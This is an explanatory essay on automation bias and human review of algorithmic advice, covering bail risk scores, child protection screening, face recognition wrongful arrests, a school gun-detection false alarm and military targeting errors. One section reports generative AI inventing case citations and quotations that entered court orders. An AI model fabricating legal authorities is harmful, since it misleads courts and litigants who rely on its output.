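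A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard only the level. Suppose a man has a case pending (7 points), misdemeanour convictions (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no settled address (2). With 13 points, he is classed as moderate risk. If nobody can verify his income, he gets a fourteenth point and is classed as high risk, although his chance of misconduct has probably changed very little.

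*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) distinguishes a prediction, which ranks defendants by risk, from a recommendation, which attaches an action to a level of risk. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a decision threshold, and choosing the threshold requires an opinion about how bad each kind of error is. In Kentucky, 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, but only 32 percent of defendants avoided money bail in the spring of 2011. The legislature later asked judges to be far more lenient by recommending release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14 points. With the same predictions, a cut-off of 4 points would have roughly matched what judges were already doing.

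The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, separates scoring from recommending. Everywhere it is used, the same formula produces scores from nine facts its designers chose: the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. Each jurisdiction then applies its own rules to convert the scores into a recommendation, so two counties can give opposite advice about defendants with identical records.

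### What better predictions could achieve

Judges could make much better bail decisions, according to Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and estimated what would happen if it chose whom to release. By their estimate, the city could have jailed 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime, or jailed the same number and had about a quarter less crime.

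Both gains come from ranking defendants' risk more accurately. The judges had released many of the defendants the algorithm rated most dangerous and jailed others it rated safe, so jailing some of the first group and releasing some of the second would have reduced both kinds of error. In signal detection terms, the algorithm had a higher ROC curve than the judges, and the city could have used it to reduce either false positives or false negatives.

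However, the estimate is for a court in which the algorithm makes the decisions. As Albright points out, judges usually keep the final say, so the relevant comparison is between judges who have an algorithm and judges who don't. The gain then depends on which recommendations judges follow.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

On 8 June 2011, a Kentucky law began requiring judges to consider a defendant's risk level, which had been optional. The law also recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason to the official on the telephone, even just the words "flight risk".

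In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) evaluated the law using records of more than a million criminal cases. She found that judges changed the bail they set considerably, but the number of people who left jail before trial rose only slightly. Over time, judges drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and arrests of released defendants also rose a little. The law therefore seems to have prevented some false positives but caused some false negatives, a result well short of what Kleinberg and colleagues had calculated.

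Albright used the same law to study why judges had changed their decisions. The main change in June 2011 was the recommendation. Officials calculated the score the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, and judges could learn the risk level both before and after the law.

She compares two models of how a recommendation might affect a judge's decisions. In the first, it affects them only by giving the judge information about the defendant's risk. A judge who already knows that a defendant is a moderate risk learns nothing from a recommendation that follows automatically from that risk level, so it should not change the judge's decisions.

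In the second model, the recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. Albright assumes that judges care about damage to their reputations, and that a judge sets money bail when

P(misconduct if released) × cost of a visible mistake > P(detained if given money bail) × cost of detaining someone

A judge's visible mistakes are releases that go wrong. If a recommendation lets her share the blame for such a release, she has less to lose and will release people who pose a somewhat higher risk.

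Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge loses 10 units of reputation for a visible mistake and 2 for detaining someone. Half of the defendants who receive money bail can't pay, so her expected loss from setting it is 1. She sets money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10 percent. If the recommendation halves her loss from a mistake to 5 units, her threshold rises to 20 percent. She now releases defendants between 10 and 20 percent without money bail, although nobody has changed their estimate of the risk.

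The Kentucky data fit the second model better. Albright compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off of 14 with those who scored just above it. Before the law, those just below were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge was told their risk was "moderate" rather than "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40 percent of the rate at which defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, which was 16 percent.

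Part of that increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law required them to consider it. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The jump in leniency at that border was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the remaining 20 percent, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised leniency by 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions for these marginal cases.

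She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who scored zero points. Judges can tell without a score that these defendants are low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

These results are strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that judges follow them to avoid blame. A judge told that a defendant is a "moderate" risk doesn't know what percentage that means, so a recommendation to release him could suggest that the danger is smaller than she had thought. Judges might also have followed the recommendations because they believed the legislature was entitled to set policy, or because finding a reason to override took effort. The misdemeanour cases make the first of these alternatives less likely but can't exclude the others. Albright claims only that her results are consistent with lower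 liability. Her data from before the law cover less than three months. She also measured bail decisions rather than misconduct, so she can't say whether the additional lenient decisions were correct.

### Cover from blame

*Reputational cover* is the protection from blame that a decision-maker gains by following a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Albright cites a news report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

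Judges and other officials who can defend a decision by pointing to a risk score may also be blamed for departing from one. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics said, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A judge who thinks a high-risk label is wrong has to weigh the possibility of similar criticism against the injustice of treating the defendant too harshly, which few people will notice.

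Recommendations have changed decisions elsewhere too. Albright describes a study by Hausman of American immigration officials, who released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which officials had miscalculated the recommended sentencing range. Judges gave longer sentences when the range was too high and shorter ones when it was too low.

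If reputation matters to judges, they should follow recommendations more often when the public is watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this with bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, judges standing for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual rate soon after the election.

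Misconduct rates changed little, so the additional detentions seem to have prevented little misconduct, and many were probably false positives. Reputational cover would explain the pattern, since releasing someone against the algorithm's advice is riskiest for a judge just before an election. But judges without algorithms also become harsher before elections, and a harsher judge will agree with more recommendations to detain even if she never looks at them. The election result shows that scrutiny did not lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively, but it does not show how much of their harshness came from the algorithm's advice.

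### What overrides do to accuracy

A judge can override a recommendation because she disagrees about the defendant's risk, or because she agrees about the risk but would accept more of it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 commit misconduct. The algorithm would instead release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If only 14 of them would commit misconduct, the judge's choices have added two cases for the same number of releases. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants as the algorithm does would release the same 80 people, so the comparison would show no difference.

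The judge will have jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Very lenient judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the behaviour of their defendants shows roughly how all such defendants would behave. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by extending the trend in behaviour across judges.

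NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) examines judges' decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges saw scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

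The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, seemingly because they made better use of information it lacked. They weren't just more cautious about disagreeing with it, since they overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

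Some of the difference came from how judges reacted to recent cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other defendants, including low-risk ones. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to NBER's chart. The more accurate judges showed no such pattern. An unrelated crime is almost no evidence of the next defendant's risk, so following the algorithm would have protected these defendants from noise in the judges' decisions.

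The 90 percent figure depends on the estimated outcomes of jailed defendants. Without assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Angelova and colleagues got similar answers from several ways of estimating the outcomes, including one that extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, which makes the result much more credible than that range suggests. Judges might also care about things the algorithm doesn't measure, but the law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers examined missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests separately.

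Every judge in the data saw the scores, so the study has no unaided judges for comparison and doesn't show that the algorithm made judges worse. Judges who do badly when they override an algorithm may still do better than they would have without one. The study also doesn't show that judges should ignore what they know.

### Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Dane County, Wisconsin, compared decisions made with and without a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the PSA was available in a randomly selected half of first hearings. The officials deciding these cases, called commissioners, could release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or set cash bail.

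*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), an early analysis of the trial, shows most clearly how officials used the advice. It reports how often their decisions matched the recommendation in 1,891 cases. These counts imply the following rates of cash bail.

| Defendants | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 26% |
| Recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
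| Recommendation was a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

Almost the same share of defendants had to pay cash bail with and without the PSA, but with it, those who had to pay were more often the people for whom it recommended cash bail. The official still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases in which it was available.

Did this change in who had to pay reduce errors? Random assignment makes it possible to answer without knowing how the defendants who received cash bail would have behaved. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the score, judges release 700, of whom 560 behave and 140 do not. With the score, they again release 700, of whom 570 behave and 130 do not. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, about the same number in each, say *q*, would behave if released. The false positives are those of the *q* whom the judge did not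 release:

errors without the score = 140 + (*q* − 560)

errors with the score = 130 + (*q* − 570)

The difference is 20 errors whatever *q* may be. In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference at all.

They also estimated that the PSA by itself would have produced more errors overall than the official, especially false positives, for both missed court dates and violent crime. Its recommendations were harsher than the official's decisions. A large language model also classified defendants less accurately than the official did.

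This result and the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm can both be true, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations at the threshold the county had chosen. When most defendants would behave if released, a strict threshold produces many false positives even if the ranking is good. The scores may also differ in quality, since the one in the mid-Atlantic city predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

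The final results of the Dane County trial suggest that its score was weak. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) followed the defendants for two years. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it was not. But 28 percent of defendants in the PSA group and 27 percent in the other group faced a new arrest or charge, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly either. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had suggested that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter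 for risky men.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guess. One is that the PSA did not sort defendants well by risk in this county, where those with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would commit misconduct after one bail decision but not after another. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented little misconduct by improving the choice between cash bail and a signature bond. Such a score could still have spared harmless people the cost of bail, but the PSA didn't reduce the time defendants spent in jail.

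A second trial, in four Utah counties, involved judges who were harsher than the score. They decided without a hearing, from paper files that included the charges and a police officer's account of the arrest. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases. Judges set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases when they couldn't see it and in 46.1 percent when they could. They went against about 80 percent of the recommendations to release when they couldn't see them and about 72 percent when they could.

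The Utah judges may have been making many false positives. In the group without the PSA, 14 percent of the defendants who got cash bail against its recommendation had an arrest for a new offence within two years, compared with 10 percent of those whom both the judge and the PSA would have released. But the 14 percent figure would probably have been higher if none of these defendants had spent time in jail, where a new arrest in the study's sense was impossible.

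Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know whether bail would change what a defendant does, but a risk score estimates only what the defendant will do if released without bail. They divide defendants into four types.

| Type | New arrest if released without bail? | New arrest if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless (the paper's term) | Yes | Yes |

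Cash bail prevents an arrest for some high-risk defendants ("preventable" cases) but not for others ("hopeless" cases), yet both groups get the same risk score. Imai and colleagues propose a *triage score* that would account for the outcomes with and without cash bail, though they haven't built one for any court. Under their approach, whether Utah's judges decided better with the PSA depends on how much harm cash bail itself does. The judges' decisions were more lenient with the PSA, so the more harm bail does, the better those decisions look.

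*Man and machine* (2026), a review, finds that the evidence so far shows at most modest effects of risk scores on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions fits this finding better than it first appears to, because it amounts to only 5 or 6 more lenient decisions per 100 marginal cases.

### How judges talk about scores

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some called it useless or a waste of time. She attributed this less to a general distrust of algorithms than to local habits, changes that had weakened the tool, and poor communication about it. A judge who never reads a score makes no commission errors because of it, but also gets no help with her own mistakes.

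Others mention a score when it supports their decision. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending cases, one for an attack on his fiancée. The official called it "a close call", then ordered a signature bond and said he would go along with the PSA. He may have been undecided until he saw the recommendation, or he may have already favoured release and welcomed the support.

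If judges cite risk scores mainly when they agree with them, court transcripts will exaggerate how much the scores matter. A researcher who counted those citations would miss many of the hearings in which the judge overrode the score without mentioning it. The trials avoid this problem by comparing decisions rather than explanations.

### Wrong scores in child protection

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a *call screener* at a child protection agency makes a similar choice about whether to send an investigator. Investigating a safe family is a false positive and can frighten the children and parents. Dismissing a report about a child who is then hurt is a false negative.

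In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare screeners see a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the chance that authorities will remove a child from home within two years. A technical fault led the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

The screeners used the scores, but they were less likely to follow one that was wrong, even where rejecting its recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They resisted many of the errors without knowing that the software was faulty.

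Having other information probably helped the screeners recognize wrong scores. They had heard what the caller alleged and could look up the family's records, so a score that was far too low or too high would conflict with what they knew. Radiologists in the experiments with planted errors had much less independent information, since they and the supposed AI were judging the same image. The Allegheny result is also observational. The fault didn't affect cases at random, and the right decision may have been unusually clear in the cases with wrong scores.

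Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool (*The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, 2022). Teams discussing reports of possible abuse received the score for some reports but not others. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the team had the score. This is better evidence of benefit than more agreement with the algorithm would be, because the agency exists to prevent harms such as injuries. But severe injuries are rare, so a few cases can change the estimate considerably.

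The teams did not simply investigate whomever the algorithm ranked highest. Grimon and Mills infer from notes of the discussions that having the score let the teams concentrate on other important features of the allegation. If so, the score helped by summarising the family's history for them, which left more time to consider what the caller had said. Unlike most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, these workers seem to have added something useful to the algorithm's prediction.

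### Invented citations in court orders

Generative AI has introduced a kind of error to courts that risk scores can't cause. When asked for legal authorities, a language model can convincingly cite a case that doesn't exist or make up a quotation from a real one.

In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals ruled on such an order in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case. A trial judge had refused to reopen the divorce, relying on two decisions that nobody could find. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order. The same lawyer represented the husband on appeal and filed a brief that cited more fictitious cases. The appeals court suspected that generative AI had invented the cases, cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

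In July 2025, two federal judges took back faulty rulings. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case that contained false quotations and misstated how earlier cases had ended. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that named people who weren't parties to the lawsuit and misquoted the state law at issue. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025, both judges blamed AI-assisted drafts. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both wrote that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

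These are commission errors, but no judge had considered an AI's advice and been persuaded by it. In the federal cases, AI-written text entered the public record under a judge's name because the people who should have checked it had not yet done so. In Georgia, the judge may not have known that AI could have been involved.

Checking whether a cited case exists takes a few minutes, and lawyers on the losing side have a strong reason to do it. They raised the errors within days in the Mississippi case and about three weeks after the ruling in the New Jersey case. The wife in Georgia had to appeal before a court cancelled the order against her. A litigant without a lawyer might never have discovered that the cases did not exist.

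## How do errors change in policing, security screening and military targeting?

A detective cannot check a face recognition match as easily as a lawyer can check a citation, which takes a few minutes to look up. The software chose the photograph because it resembles the suspect, so comparing the faces again will probably only confirm the resemblance.

### Why a large database returns lookalikes

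Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two such lists are. A passport gate compares a traveller with the single photograph in her passport. In a criminal investigation, the software usually compares an image of an unknown person, such as a frame from a security camera, with every photograph in a database. As *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* explains, the software then returns a list of candidates, and an examiner decides which of them, if any, is the person in the image.

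The more photographs the software searches, the more likely it is to find a stranger who looks like the suspect. If a program wrongly matched two different people once in every million comparisons, a passport gate using it would have a one-in-a-million chance of accepting someone who carries a random stranger's passport. But Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that police in Michigan have searched a database of 49 million photographs. At the same error rate, that search would return about 49 false matches.

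A stricter threshold would remove most of those matches but keep the ones that look most like the suspect. If the suspect has no photograph in the database, every match is false (*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, 2024).

People are bad at choosing from the lists of possible matches that facial recognition software produces. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes an experiment in which White and colleagues showed people a face and the eight most similar photographs from a database of millions. Participants found the right person in 45 percent of the lists that included that person, and correctly rejected 45 percent of the lists that did not. Passport officers who used this kind of software every day got more than half of the lists wrong, as did students. Specialist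 facial examiners do better but still make errors in about 30 percent of simulated searches.

Better software can make the examiner's job harder. Argueta and colleagues cite a study by Clothier and colleagues in which examiners worked with candidate lists from an older program and a newer, more accurate one. The newer program's wrong candidates were more convincing. With its lists, examiners chose the right person less often when he was listed, and rejected the whole list less often when he wasn't, than they did with the older program's lists.

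*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured how this difficulty grows as the threshold rises. In the study, 801 untrained volunteers viewed pairs of photographs, mostly of two different people whom one of four commercial programs had scored as highly similar. The volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches that would pass only a lenient threshold and 21 percent of those that would pass a strict one, so the share they caught fell from about 91 to 79 percent. The share they missed more than doubled, which the paper's discussion wrongly describes as detection falling by more than half.

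A strict threshold can still be the safer choice. The following figures apply the volunteers' error rates to a million comparisons between different people.

| Threshold | False matches by the software | Share that reviewers accept | False matches that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (1 error in 1,000 comparisons) | 1,000 | 8.5% | 85 |
| Strict (1 error in 100,000 comparisons) | 10 | 21% | about 2 |

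Reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors under the strict threshold, but far fewer get through because there are so few to begin with. Police lose this protection if they look at the top candidates regardless of their scores.

The volunteers saw sharp, well-lit photographs, which security cameras seldom provide. They also failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches. But Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs available at each threshold, so reviewers might catch more of the software's ordinary mistakes. Under the strict threshold, the volunteers' error rate depended on which program had picked the pairs, although the four programs were about equally accurate. An agency that compared only the programs' accuracy would not learn which one made mistakes its staff could spot.

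### How a verdict changes what people accept

Reviewers at work usually know what the software has decided, but Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers did not. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of that knowledge. They asked 223 volunteers to judge 12 pairs of faces, each with a label that read "same person" or "different people" and supposedly came from a computer or another person. Another 120 volunteers judged the same pairs without labels. Half of the labels were wrong, so they contained no useful information.

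| Label | Different people wrongly accepted as the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers who read the label "same person" accepted more false matches and more genuine ones. The labels shifted their decision threshold without making them measurably worse at telling faces apart. This is evidence against the idea that labels do harm by distracting people from the faces, because distracted volunteers should have become worse at telling them apart.

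Labels from a computer and from a person had almost the same effect, even though volunteers trusted other people less than a computer to identify faces. A police force would therefore gain little by having a colleague announce the match instead of the software. It would do better to have a second examiner compare the faces without knowing that anyone had found a match. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) describes a weaker check, in which the second examiner compares only the camera image and the chosen photograph, without seeing the other candidates, but still knows that a colleague picked that photograph.

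Unlike the worthless labels in Howard and colleagues' experiment, real software is usually right. Carragher and Hancock gave 53 people the verdicts of a simulated program that judged 82 of 84 pairs correctly, and told them truthfully that it was 97.6 percent accurate. The participants' accuracy rose from 75 percent without the program to 83 percent with it, still below the 97.6 percent they would have scored by copying every verdict.

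At that accuracy, a participant made about 14 errors in 84 pairs. The program made only two, so at least 12 of the participant's errors came from overruling a correct verdict. By the break-even rule for checkers described earlier, a person checking a program this accurate has to be about 41 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a correct one. The participants fell far short of that ratio. They did somewhat worse on the pairs the program got wrong than they had without its help, although the experiment included only four such pairs.

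Carragher and Hancock ran another experiment to test whether the program's mistakes were too hard for people to spot. This time, the program made mistakes only on pairs that more than 89 percent of people judge correctly by themselves. Participants still often failed to correct it.

Border officers, by contrast, are tempted to dismiss the machine's warnings. European rules require automatic passport gates to accept fewer than 0.1 percent of impostors and to refuse fewer than 5 percent of genuine travellers. Suppose 10,000 people use the gates and one of them is an impostor. If the gates refuse 4 percent of genuine travellers, they will send about 400 of them to an officer along with the impostor. Howard and colleagues suggest that officers may get into the habit of attributing refusals to harmless causes, such as a new beard or bad lighting.

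The officer still has a better chance of catching the impostor among 401 people than among 10,000. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that software helped people find rare impostors but could also bias their decisions. Queues may increase that bias, since *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on automation when they had less time.

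### How a lookalike becomes a suspect

Police often test a face recognition match with a *photo lineup*, in which a witness looks at the suspect's photograph among several *fillers*, photographs of people the police know to be innocent. The lineup may not provide the separate evidence it is supposed to, because the software has already searched for the face most like the offender's. If the software's match is wrong, a witness who remembers the offender well may pick the same wrong person.

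Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students. Each student learned a man's face from several photographs, took a short break and then viewed a lineup of six photographs, one at a time. Most lineups omitted the man and instead included the most similar face that software had found in a collection of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 photographs.

| Photographs searched | Students who picked the lookalike | Students who picked a filler | Students who correctly picked nobody |
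|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Picking a filler does little harm, because the police know the filler is innocent. Picking the lookalike can send someone to jail, and students did this more than twice as often with the largest collection. Students who made a choice with that collection were also more confident than those who chose with the collection of 5,000, but not significantly more confident than those who chose with the collection of 500.

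The experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men, and the largest collection came from a later version of the photograph archive, so something other than its size may explain part of the jump. But even that collection was about 2,000 times smaller than the one in Michigan, which probably contains much closer lookalikes.

The Michigan search led police to arrest Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches from a Detroit shop. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the one it had ranked ninth. Detroit police then showed a lineup to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. She picked Williams by making the same comparison as the examiner, so the police had no independent evidence that he had been in the shop.

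Other arrests went ahead despite obvious differences between the suspect and the offender. In 2019, Detroit police charged Michael Oliver over an incident caught on video, although he had tattoos on his arms and the man in the video had no visible tattoos. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023, but the victim had not described a pregnant woman. The police had used an old photograph of her in the lineup, although a newer one was available.

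In New York in 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after the victim picked him from a lineup. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, to bank fraud, and she spent more than five months in jail. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The case became widely known in March 2026.

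Checking someone's height or location requires no skill at comparing faces, and it provides evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance that led the software to choose the photograph. Argueta and colleagues list nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition search and a witness's mistaken identification. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this list, because police don't publish how many arrests follow such searches, and other innocent people may never have cleared their names.

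Some rules now require police to have evidence beyond a face recognition match. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition result or on a lineup that follows directly from one. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 requires police to have other evidence against someone identified by face recognition before they can hold a lineup.

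### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with an empty bag of Doritos. Software that searched the school's camera footage for guns flagged the bag as a possible weapon. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found nothing.

People had reviewed the alert before the police came. Omnilert, the company that makes the software, said that its staff had looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district's safety team. The district's security department reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. But the principal didn't realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

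The company's reviewers therefore forwarded the software's false positive, and the district's reviewers caught it. The correction didn't stop the police because the principal could act on the alert without waiting for the district's decision. She also had good reason to hurry, since people could have died during a delay of a few minutes if the gun had been real, while calling the police for nothing would normally seem a small mistake.

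Omnilert said that the process had "functioned as intended", and the district's superintendent also defended the system. The software had sent its warning to people for review, as they said, but a review protects a student only if the person who calls the police learns the result first.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

Military crews sometimes have minutes or less to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*.

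The *Vincennes* had a combat system called Aegis, which tracks aircraft by radar and can guide missiles to them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew instead reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship. According to the Navy's investigation, the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

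Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, treat this as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output. That description is probably too strong, because it implies the crew knew what the system showed and chose not to believe it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. People who expect an attack can misread an accurate display without having any opinion about the machine's reliability.

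The system's design may have contributed too. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and reused the old number for a distant military aircraft. According to one later explanation, the captain asked about the old number and was told about the military aircraft, which was descending.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system misclassified two friendly aircraft. Patriot crews shot them down, killing two British airmen and one American pilot. In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery by mistake.

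The British aircraft, a Tornado jet, was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an enemy missile aimed at radars. Britain's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal, which tells friendly forces not to shoot, was probably not working. The Patriot crew had trained to recognise general types of threat but had little practice in spotting the system's false alarms.

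Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace the Patriot errors partly to how the Army used the system. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said training relied on repetitive drills rather than judgment. In some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the launch and did so based on a wrong identification.

Aegis and Patriot could do almost the same things without human help, but the Navy gave people a larger part in the decision. Several sailors on an Aegis ship help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. But the rules crews followed could still make a false positive more likely. A 1991 Navy training manual required crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it did not send the correct identification signal and time was short. The manual also stated that the identification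 equipment might be faulty.

These disasters can't show which service had the safer approach. Researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft each system correctly identified, and how often crews corrected the system's identifications or made them worse. Even a tiny error rate can be dangerous when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy ones, as they did in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, and a single flight could pass several Patriot batteries.

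### Testing advice about whom to shoot

Experiments can show how often people follow bad military advice, but they don't reproduce the danger. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

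People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Few in that last group were real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also young and had attended university. The following results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

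| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages for wrong advice look low partly because they also count the rounds in which the AI was right. Using only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

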